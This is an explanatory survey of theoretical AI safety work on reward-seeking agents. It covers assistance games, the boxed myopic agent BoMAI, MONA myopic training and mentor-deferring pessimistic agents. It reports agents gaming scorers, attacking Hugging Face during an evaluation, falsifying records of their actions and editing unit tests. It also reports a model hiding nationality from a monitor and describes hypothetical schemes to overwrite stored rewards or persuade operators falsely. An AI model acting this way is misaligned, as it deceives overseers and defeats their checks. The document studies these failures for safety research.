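The commenter thinks assistance games describe the problem better. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell defines them as sequential decision problems with two players, a person and an AI that tries to maximise the person's utility. The AI is unsure what the person wants and learns it from them.

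Suppose a person wants either report A or report B, and the AI assigns each a probability of 1/2. Delivering A is worth 1 if the person wants A, delivering B is worth 0.2 if the person wants B, and delivering the wrong report is worth 0. The AI can ask a fair question or a loaded one that makes everyone answer "A".

| What the AI does | Expected value if it takes answers at face value | Expected value in the assistance game |
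|---|---|---|
| Asks the fair question | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks the loaded question, then delivers A | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An AI that takes a person's answers at face value prefers to ask a loaded question. In the assistance game, the person's wish is a fixed fact, and an answer that everybody would give is no evidence about it, so the AI prefers a fair question. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it works like Bayesian updating about a fact that the agent can't change, and shows that the agent can't manipulate such a process. The paper gives the example of a program that earns reward when a user types the correct password, and so has a reason to tell the user the password.

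This protection relies on the AI's model of how people's answers relate to their wishes. An AI that didn't know the question was loaded would be misled by the answer, and would have the same incentive as one that takes answers at face value. The premises about reward can also apply in a new form. Cohen and colleagues find that any agent that learns about its goal from observations can never fully distinguish a message from what the message refers to. For example, an AI could give some weight to the hypothesis that what people want is to say "thank you", and no thanks it receives could refute that. Cohen and colleagues are still concerned about some remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. The same worry seems to apply to people, who also receive every message through their senses yet usually learn what others want. So the size of the problem depends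 on how much weight the learner gives to the wrong hypotheses, which is the issue in premise 3.

AIXI Labs concedes that it needs a more rigorous case for its belief about convergence, and that it is unsure how closely real agents will follow the ideal. Its open questions include how agents reason about themselves as they improve, and how limited computation affects their preference for simple hypotheses. It still thinks that today's AI systems resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook reinforcement learning. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* also defends AIXI as an idealisation of large neural networks' bias towards simplicity. This bias is evidence about how networks predict, but it doesn't establish that they plan to maximise reward over long horizons. Wyeth, who works at AIXI Labs, provisionally makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture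 the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This seems easier to defend, because a model can show how a system might fail without predicting how often systems will fail that way.

Part of the disagreement concerns what developers will build. The critic's account of present training gives little reason to think that an agent would be safe if it worked for months and learned from reward throughout, and companies have a strong commercial interest in such agents. But anyone who uses the reward-provision argument against a particular system should first check that the system still receives reward, plans far ahead, and can gain access to the reward signal.

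### Proved safe only in the limit

Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that even if designers solved the problem of learning what people want, a proof of safety would still have to allow for failure at any finite time. A correct value learner treats its observations as evidence of what people would endorse on reflection, and it could presumably learn almost any values from suitable observations. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so that sequence has a positive probability of appearing there, whatever people want. Nobody can therefore prove that the agent is safe throughout its life with probability 1.

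This argument no longer works in the limit, because the proportion of flipped bits settles at a small long-run average that a competent learner can allow for. Cohen does not consider the agent unsafe and says he would willingly accept the risk. He asks whether designers can aim for any guarantee stronger than asymptotic safety.

A commenter replied that, given such a capable learner, it should be possible to prove a bound of the form "by time $T$, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$", where $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows. For example, an agent might have to learn which of two options people prefer from independent answers that are each right 90% of the time. If it follows the majority after $n$ answers, it is wrong with probability at most $0.6^n$. The probability that it is ever wrong from the 20th answer onwards is at most the sum of these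 bounds, which is below 1 in 10,000. From the 50th answer onwards, it is below 1 in 40 billion. The risk is never exactly zero, but a designer could decide how many answers the agent needs before it may do anything serious.

The calculation requires the errors to be independent. If somebody, or the agent itself, has corrupted the channel, all 50 answers can be wrong, and more answers don't help. Kosoy's delegative agent has a regret bound that covers its whole life, but the bound also assumes an uncorrupted channel: the advisor must never let the agent's inputs or the advice become corrupt, though a later version tolerates a small probability of this. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* derives another regret bound, for an agent that never perceives its reward directly and has to estimate it by experiments that may reduce that reward. These results support the reply that useful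 bounds are possible in restricted settings.

The commenter did not expect anything better than asymptotic results in general environments. A defender of the delegative approach suggested assuming that, except in catastrophes, a baseline policy never falls so far behind the best course that the agent can't catch up in a limited time. Another participant objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The defender answered that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately. A bound of this kind would be more informative than an asymptotic result, but catastrophes would need a separate argument.

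### What evaluated systems have done

Marklund and colleagues regard most documented examples of reward hacking as benign, and cite recent reports of coding agents that changed unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified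 records of the agents' own actions, all on a small scale.

This confirms that current systems can treat the scoring process as something to investigate and influence, as premises 1 and 2 suggest for more advanced agents. It also shows that an agent can be wrong about the scorer. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, and they put much of their effort into defeating a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented.

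METR's investigation doesn't confirm that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was only maximising its own score. Earlier incidents during training were outside METR's scope, so the investigation can't determine whether training on reward produced the behaviour. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and acknowledges that its data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. To analyse the transcripts, it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that METR had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity, and that it used one of the models involved to read the transcripts. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to get more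 information.

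## A boxed agent that plans one episode at a time

Making an agent short-sighted can weaken its incentive to take control of its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that tries to maximize reward only within its current episode and can't affect the outside world until that episode is over. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. It also proves, under one more assumption, that BoMAI probably ends up with no incentive to change anything outside its room, which is what the paper means by "unambitious". When the paper was published, no other single algorithm had been proven to have both properties.

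### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer fills in the rest of the episode with empty observations and zero rewards before the door unlocks. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside and the door has locked.

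An action in one episode can therefore change the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then every reward for that episode is fixed. Taking over the power grid might bring more reward in later episodes, but BoMAI gives those rewards no weight. The operator is there to judge tasks that need a person's judgment, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safeguard. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simpler tasks.

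The argument requires a room that no information can leave. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the shells. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. They consider vibration through the solid supports the hardest leak to close. They also consider neutrinos, of which a human body blocks about one every few years. In the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's post about an earlier version, one commenter wouldn't trust such a box to hold a superintelligence that might understand physics better than its builders. Cohen thought it extremely likely that there is no unknown way for a person or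 computer with a limited energy supply to send a signal.

### One model for planning, a mentor for exploring

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable environment in its model class. It then uses only that environment to find the policy with the highest expected total undiscounted reward for the episode.

It explores by handing over whole episodes to a mentor, who is a different person from the operator. The probability that the mentor runs episode $i$ is

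$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,G_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $G_i$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from the mentor's episode, both about the environment and about the mentor's policy. Mentee, the agent from the discussion of irreversible mistakes, uses a similar rule but can defer for a single step.

The first theorem limits how much exploring there can be:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}p_i^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

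Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior over pairs of environment and mentor policy, and the denominator is the prior weight of the true pair. The proof first takes expectations under BoMAI's own beliefs. With probability $p_i$ it gains $G_i$, which is at least $p_i/\eta$, so each episode has an expected gain of at least $p_i^2/\eta$. As in the proof for Inq, the total expected gain can't exceed the entropy, so the sum of squares is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ on average over the candidate pairs. The true pair has weight $w(\pi^h)w(\mu)$ in that average, so its bound is larger by a factor of $1/(w(\pi^h)w(\mu))$.

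Suppose there are 100 candidate environments and 10 candidate mentor policies, all equally likely, and $\eta=1$. The prior's entropy is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, and the true pair has prior weight 1/1,000, so the bound is about 6,900. Each episode with at least a 10% chance of calling the mentor adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most about 690,000. If the true pair were drawn from the prior, this limit would be about 690.

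A finite sum of squares doesn't make the number of mentor-led episodes finite. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to 1.64 but the mentor would be called infinitely often. The bound does limit the mentor's share of the work. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of mentor-led episodes among the first $n$ is at most $\sqrt{6{,}900\,n}$:

| Episodes so far | Most mentor-led episodes, on average | Share |
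|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 | 8.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 830,000 | 0.83% |

Cohen and colleagues summarise the theorem as a probability that falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. That is right if the probability declines steadily, but the bound also allows rare spikes, such as a 5% chance at around the millionth episode, where $1/\sqrt{i}$ is 0.1%. For a realistic model class, the bound is too large to be of any use to an engineer. If the true environment and the mentor's policy each have weight $2^{-1000}$, the bound is above $10^{600}$ for any prior with an entropy of at least 1 nat.

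### Catching up with the mentor

If BoMAI's priors give positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's policy, its chosen model eventually predicts the next episode accurately, whether BoMAI or the mentor is in control. For BoMAI's own policy, this follows from a theorem Hutter proved in 2009, which extends merging to predictors that use only the most probable model.

Accuracy about the mentor has to come from the exploration rule, since the mentor is in control less and less often. Suppose the chosen model is wrong by $\varepsilon$ about the probability of some course of events under the mentor. Seeing that course of events would then shift the posterior noticeably, so the expected information gain can't be negligible. If the posterior weight of the true pair never falls below $z$, the probability of calling the mentor is at least

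$$\tfrac12\,\eta\,z^3\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,\big)^2$$

(or 1, if that is smaller). Since this probability goes to zero, the error must too. With $\eta=1$ and an error of 10 percentage points, the minimum is about 1 in 60,000 if $z=0.5$ and about 1 in 8 billion if $z=0.01$. An exploration probability of one in a million would therefore rule out a 10-point error if $z=0.5$ but not if $z=0.01$, and BoMAI cannot find out what $z$ is.

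The result about reward follows because BoMAI picks the policy that its model rates highest, so the model rates that policy at least as high as the mentor's. If the model misjudges each policy's total reward by at most 0.1, BoMAI can fall short of the mentor by at most 0.2, and this bound shrinks to zero as the model's errors do. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to do far better, because no person learns everything that their observations could teach them. An operator who supplied enough data about cancer might get groundbreaking proposals even if the mentor was no good at studying cancer. None of the theorems establishes this, because the reward guarantee is only relative to the mentor.

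### The reward given and the reward stored

The room's layout ensures that outside events caused by an episode can't affect the rewards the operator gives in that episode. Cohen and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, with no path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the current rewards. But BoMAI acts on its model of the world, which may have a different structure from the diagram.

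One candidate environment, G, outputs the reward the operator *gives*. Another, S, outputs the reward the computer ultimately *stores*. As with the box and camera hypotheses, the agent can't tell the two apart from ordinary experience unless somebody has altered the memory. Under S, however, the agent has a reason to persuade the operator to do something that will later lead to a change in a memory cell.

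Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. A scheme to have the memory overwritten takes some effort, so the operator gives only 5 in total. Under S, the scheme has an 80% chance of turning every stored reward into 1, so its expected value is $0.8\times10+0.2\times5=9$. BoMAI works honestly if G is its most probable model and adopts the scheme if S is. An agent that planned with a mixture of the two would adopt the scheme once S had more than 25% of the weight. Planning with only the most probable model therefore gives some protection here, but only if that model is G.

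Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent need not behave nicely just because the causal diagram of its situation has nice properties. They call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the same episode's actions. The match has to hold for every sequence of actions, including those that BoMAI never takes. G is benign and S is not. They acknowledge that defining "real quantity" precisely in mathematics would be an enormous project, and the proof assumes only that this is possible in principle.

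### Charging for memory

To favour models like G, the prior penalises the memory that a model uses during an episode. Each candidate model is a program with two working tapes. The first has unlimited length, but the program can use it only between episodes. During an episode, while the program reads actions and outputs rewards, it can use only the second tape, which has $\ell$ cells. The model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where the designer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

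G can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and catch up afterwards on the unlimited tape. S has to output a reward that depends on what the operator will do after leaving, so it must compute those events before the episode ends, on the tape where memory use is penalized. Suppose this takes 20 extra cells. With $\beta=1/2$, the penalty divides S's prior weight by $2^{20}$, about a million. If the rest of S's program were 30 bits simpler than G's, S would still have about 1,000 times G's weight. With $\beta=1/4$, G would lead by the same factor.

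The safety proof combines three statements about the true environment $\mu$ and the model BoMAI plans with:

1. The chosen model eventually predicts everything that will happen under BoMAI's policy to within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$, with probability 1.
2. The chosen model eventually uses no more within-episode memory than $\mu$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the designer makes $\beta$ smaller.
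3. For small enough $\varepsilon$, every model that is that accurate but not benign uses more within-episode memory than $\mu$.

If the third statement is true, any model that meets the first two conditions must be benign. Cohen and colleagues prove the first two and assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. They conclude that, as $\beta$ goes to zero, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some point on approaches 1.

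The proof of the second statement groups all the models that use more memory than $\mu$. Their combined probability for the history has at most a 1 in $c$ chance of reaching $c$ times the true probability infinitely often. So $\mu$ only needs to start with more than $c$ times their combined weight. Suppose $\mu$'s program has a weight of $2^{-100}$ before the memory penalty, and the designer wants to limit this risk to 1 in 1,000. Then $\beta$ must be about $2^{-110}$. Designers can't calculate a safe $\beta$ in practice because they don't know the weight of the true program.

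A severe penalty also weakens the first theorem. If modelling the room took only 1,000 cells, a $\beta$ of $2^{-110}$ would multiply the bound on exploration by $2^{110{,}000}$, which is more than $10^{33{,}000}$. BoMAI might learn much sooner than the bound suggests, but strengthening one guarantee still weakens the other.

### How plausible is the assumption?

Intuitively, modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. To show that this is testable, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the neural-network agent with the smallest memory among those that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of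 the environment. Width generally rose with the number of variables, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24.

This is very weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't settle the matter. Programmers often choose layer widths out of habit, and nobody had tried to find the smallest network that would work. The networks for two walking tasks with 24 variables each had widths of 400 and 1,600. Several of the agents also learned values or policies directly, so their width need not reflect what a world-model would require. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would match the assumption more closely, but they found no existing data.

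Approximate models are harder cases. A program could save memory by simplifying the room slightly, then use the saved memory for a crude model of the outside world. Under the assumption, this doesn't work once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A commenter on the 2019 version raised the related difficulty that an operator thinks about the outside world while deciding what to type, so simulating later outside events might help a model predict the operator. Cohen replied that such a simulation might be partly useful but not perfectly so, and that a model without it could still do the same job faster. That argument about running time seems about as plausible for memory, but it is no closer to a proof.

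Another commenter described a model that correctly predicts rewards for anything the mentor might do and for one other action that the model selects, and predicts zero for everything else. It could lead BoMAI to take any action that earned at least as much as the mentor's best, and BoMAI would never see a false prediction. Cohen answered that the assumption would rule out the model if it selected the action for its effects outside the room, and that otherwise the model was benign. The mathematics of learning does not exclude such a model, so the safety result depends on the assumption here.

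### The 2019 objections

The first version of BoMAI penalised running time instead of memory, and included a chamber to induce amnesia in the departing operator. Paul Christiano doubted that a theorem about the limit needed the chamber. He argued that whenever a bad model changes how the agent acts, the model's predictions are wrong for actions the agent actually takes, so it loses weight. This can happen only finitely often, so the agent eventually stops acting on such models even without the chamber.

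Cohen agreed that trial and error would give a result of this form, but the agent would have to try dangerous plans. He wanted a proof that the agent comes to reject those plans without testing them. Christiano replied that the theorem did not establish anything that strong, and that many things besides memory could cause the same problem. The published version replaced the chamber and the time penalty with the memory penalty, which fits Cohen's aim better. Christiano's point still applies to the word "eventually", because the theorem would hold even for an agent that tried several dangerous plans first, as long as everything kept running as intended.

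It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, which excludes the event that S is about. If an attempt to overwrite the memory succeeded, the stored history would contain the rewards that S predicted, and Bayes' rule would give S more weight.

Christiano and Wei Dai both objected that BoMAI learns to give answers that look good to the operator, whether or not they are good. Wei Dai's example is a person who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, the operator leaves at once, and BoMAI earns a reward of at most 1 in a ten-step episode. A reassuring "no" could earn up to 10. As a partial remedy, Wei Dai suggested having the operator enter one reward for the whole episode. This removes the incentive to keep the operator in the room, but BoMAI could still be rewarded for persuasive answers that are false.

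Cohen's main reply was that a deceptive answer from an unambitious agent is not an existential danger, so people can adjust the set-up until it works. A researcher could test a proposal outside the box, or ask the agent in the next episode for the best argument against it. Wei Dai pointed out that the counterargument would also be optimised to persuade, so the operator would have to search a whole tree of arguments by hand. With three plausible objections to each claim and ten levels of argument, the operator would have 59,049 lines to follow. Cohen accepted that the search was exponential but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning.

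Wei Dai also worried about side effects that BoMAI doesn't aim at. For example, an operator might leave with a very persuasive but harmful set of ideas and spread it. Cohen thought a catastrophe of this kind would be surprising without any optimisation towards it. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might demand high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI has no other means of acting there, but this assumes the operator is still thinking clearly.

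### The unbounded dangerous period

Wei Dai asked how long BoMAI would take to become benign, and noted that a single bad episode could cause disaster. Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn early, perhaps from mentor-led episodes, that opening the door ends the reward. It would need a much more detailed model of the outside world, which it never sees directly, before it could make elaborate plans there.

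The inequality limiting models that use a lot of memory also holds over BoMAI's whole life. If $\mu$ starts with $c$ times their combined weight, there is at most a 1 in $c$ chance that any of them is *ever* the most probable model. With a small enough $\beta$, they are therefore unlikely to be a problem even in the first episode. The remaining danger comes from inaccurate models that use little memory, which the Space Requirements Assumption does not cover. These could include hypotheses containing simulated agents. Cohen made a similar observation about the earlier design, where the agent, like a self-driving car, "has to be confused to be dangerous".

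Letting the mentor run the first thousand episodes would not close this gap. Cohen found that this could deal with the earlier design's stored-reward models before the agent took control, but that the agent's model of its own behaviour would then take correspondingly longer to become accurate. The delay arises because the agent can't test predictions about its own policy while the mentor is acting.

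### The 2021 revision

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the journal version, closes a loophole in the memory penalty. A program can store information in its internal state as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one more cell. The revised prior penalizes a program for using $\ell+\log_2 S$ cells, where $S$ is the number of states. The earlier paper left part of the prior unspecified and only required it to have finite entropy. The revision gives a complete formula and proves that its entropy is finite. The Space Requirements Assumption and the leaderboard evidence are essentially unchanged.

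The revision also includes two variants for getting correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question before the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. Outside a box, either debater would have a reason to seek power in the world and use it to settle the debate.

In the other variant, BoMAI's reward depends on the accuracy of the operator's forecast, not on the operator's approval. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a future event and states a probability for it. BoMAI tries to maximise the expected logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, so moving an operator from 50% to 90% on a true statement improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11. It models the record of outcomes as a sequence that its actions can't influence, so it has no incentive to rig it. This rewards BoMAI for making the operator a better forecaster,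 although a persuasive falsehood could still earn reward if it happened to improve that forecast.

### Myopic training in practice

Nobody can run BoMAI, but developers can train a neural network to be short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the later rewards it leads to. MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits action $a$ in situation $s$ only with

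$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. BoMAI's operator is in much the same position, having to reward an answer before anyone has tried it outside.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward that the designer would not want to give. Farquhar and colleagues prove from a causal diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to tempt the agent:

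- A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high and its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA it had a lower measured reward and better code.
- The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model concealed nationality in the tone of the summary, and described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor found almost nothing. The MONA agent did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
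- In a grid world, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents that optimised over many steps blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks. The MONA agent pushed in one.

Both methods received the same rewards at each step in these comparisons, so the difference came from how far ahead training optimized. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had prompted the coding model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The results show that networks can learn multi-step hacks and that a short horizon can prevent them. The experiments didn't test whether a capable agent would come to believe its reward was the stored number.

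The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result determined the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy. Overseers therefore have to judge steps by whether they look like good ideas, not by whether the plan worked, even though that is the most convenient feedback. As a result, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find a move like AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts.

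Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to do much harm. They recommended improving monitoring first and saving MONA for more capable systems or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to accept that current agents are too weak to do much harm.

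MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. BoMAI optimises over a whole episode, so it can still use several messages to win an operator's trust and then exploit it. Shorter episodes would reduce that risk but leave the operator less time to check a difficult answer.

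## Agents that avoid what their mentors have never done

BoMAI's safety theorem would hold even if the agent tried several dangerous plans early on. When a single mistake could be irreversible, a designer needs a guarantee that covers every action from the first. Theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for agents that do something only after a mentor has done it.

### Planning for the worst among the probable models

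Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent whose caution depends on a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the candidate environments by posterior weight, and keep the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior.
2. Find the policy whose worst-case value among these candidates is highest. Call that value $Y$.
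3. Draw one environment and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and calculate the value $X$ of following that mentor in that environment.
4. Let the mentor act if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y=0$. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose candidates A, B and C have 90%, 7% and 3% of the posterior, and a delivery robot's usual route has value 0.6 in all three. A shortcut has value 0.9 in A and C, but in B it ends in a river and has value 0. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the shortcut because its average value is about 0.84. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimist plans with A and B, rates the shortcut at 0 and keeps to the usual route. With $\beta=0.85$, it plans with A alone and takes the shortcut.

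The cautious version may still learn about the shortcut. If it is sure the mentor would take it, and the random amount in step 4 is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks for help with probability of about 14%. One safe trip by the mentor would refute B.

If the pessimistic agent's priors include the true environment and the mentor's policy, its value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. Mentee has similar guarantees, but it can still destroy itself through a confident mistake. Another theorem about the pessimistic agent addresses such mistakes.

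The theorem concerns events that a program can detect, within a set time limit, from the history up to and including the latest action. For an event $E$, let $\mu_E$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and then gives reward 0 forever. Then

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The weight of $\mu$ has at most a 1 in $c$ chance of ever falling to $1/c$ of its prior value, and the same holds for $\mu_E$ until $E$ happens. So if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ probably stays among the candidates that the agent plans with, and any plan that begins by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks a plan with a higher worst-case value if there is one and otherwise asks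 the mentor, without needing to be told what $E$ is.

The required pessimism is extreme. If $\mu$ takes 100 bits to describe and $E$ takes another 100, $w(\mu_E)$ is about $2^{-200}$, and limiting the risk to 1 in 1,000 requires $1-\beta$ to be about $2^{-210}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act for the first $N$ steps, and the posterior would then serve as a new prior with much more weight on $\mu$. That helps with the 100 bits for $\mu$ but not with the 100 bits for $E$. The results about performance and asking are asymptotic, so they don't determine how long such a cautious agent would depend on its mentor.

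Even an extremely pessimistic agent does not always copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter found an example in which the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent eventually picks heads on more than half of all steps. An observer looking for a slight bias will become 99% certain of it, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

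That is good for reward, but it exposes a gap in the safety theorem. A program can detect the event "the observer has just become 99% certain", so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't complete it. The event is still sure to happen, so the mentor will usually complete it, with an innocent toss that follows a long run of heads chosen by the agent. A mentor who would never cause a disaster from a fresh start might still cause one from a position the agent has created.

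### An imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses an ordinary average instead of the worst case. The true environment's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model class also contains environments that can give a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number such as 1,000. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying a new scheme and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose.

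At each step $t$ the agent works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate $V^*_\xi$, the highest value that any policy has in the mixture. If it is $-1$ or less, let a mentor act.
2. Otherwise, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, pick a mentor at random and hand over control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen call this a rollout.
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes-optimal action.

A small suspicion is enough to trigger the override in step 1. With $L=1{,}000$, suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.2% chance that every reward from now on will be $-1{,}000$. Even if it expected the maximum reward otherwise, its predicted value would be $0.998-2$, or about $-1.002$.

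Overrides can't go on forever if the prior includes the true environment. A predicted value of $-1$ requires the mixture to give negative rewards, averaged over the discount weights, a probability of at least $1/L$. No negative reward ever comes, so every such forecast adds to the mixture's prediction error, and the total error can't exceed $\ln(1/w)$. The expected number of overrides over the agent's whole life is at most

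$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w .$$

The random rollouts let the agent learn what its mentors can achieve. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps used for rollouts and the agent's regret against its best mentor are both of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This regret bound is progress, because in 2020 Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error.

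"Regret" here means the sum of the *squared* gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's, with both values measured from the agent's present history. It therefore excludes any reward that the agent has already made unattainable, just as asymptotic optimality does. The bound still implies that the average gap shrinks to zero, roughly like $T^{-1/6}$.

### Measuring how new a situation is

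The safety theorem needs a measure of novelty. The *stopping complexity* of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history bit by bit and halts right after its last bit. The *stopping probability*, $M_{\text{stop}}$, is the probability that a program made of random bits would halt at exactly that point.

If a program of $K$ bits can recognise an event, then a slightly longer program can halt the first time the event happens, so that moment has a stopping probability of at least about $2^{-K}$. The stopping probability falls as the event recurs, because "halt at the 5,000th occurrence" takes more bits than "halt at the first". A program halts at most once, so the stopping probabilities along any history add up to at most 1, and no more than 1,000 moments in the agent's life can have a stopping probability above 1 in 1,000.

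Novelty in this sense is unrelated to danger. "Halt at step $2^{20}$" is also a short program, so if $L$ is large enough, the agent will hand control to a mentor at that step even if the step is unremarkable.

### Why the agent never sets the precedent

The safety proof works by finding pessimistic hypotheses that the agent's prior already contains:

1. Take any program that describes an ordinary environment, and any halting program of the kind just described. A third program can run the two side by side. It gives the ordinary rewards until the halting program stops, and $-L$ forever after. Combining them takes a fixed number of extra bits, $b$.
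2. Until it halts, the combined program makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so past experience is no evidence against it.
3. At any history $h$, the agent must therefore give a probability of at least $2^{-b}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ to permanent disaster starting now.
4. Every reward outside the disaster is at most 1, so $V^*_\xi(h)\le 1-(L+1)\,2^{-b}M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. If $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is at least $2^{b+1}/(L+1)$, the predicted value is $-1$ or less, and a mentor takes over.
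5. The same inequality holds just after an action. If an action would complete a sufficiently simple event for the first time, its value is $-1$ or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a value above $-1$, so it never takes the one that completes the event.

It follows that the optimising policy never triggers $E$ until a mentor has, provided that $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant. A larger $L$ makes the agent wait for more than one precedent. If $L$ is 1,000 times this minimum, the mentors must trigger $E$ 36 times before the agent can do so by its own choice.

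This guarantee is stronger than the pessimist's because it holds with certainty, not just with high probability. It doesn't require the true environment to be in the model class, since the proof uses only the agent's beliefs about each history. The limits on overrides and regret do require the prior to support the true environment. An agent whose model class left out the true environment might call its mentors constantly, but its own planning still wouldn't set a precedent.

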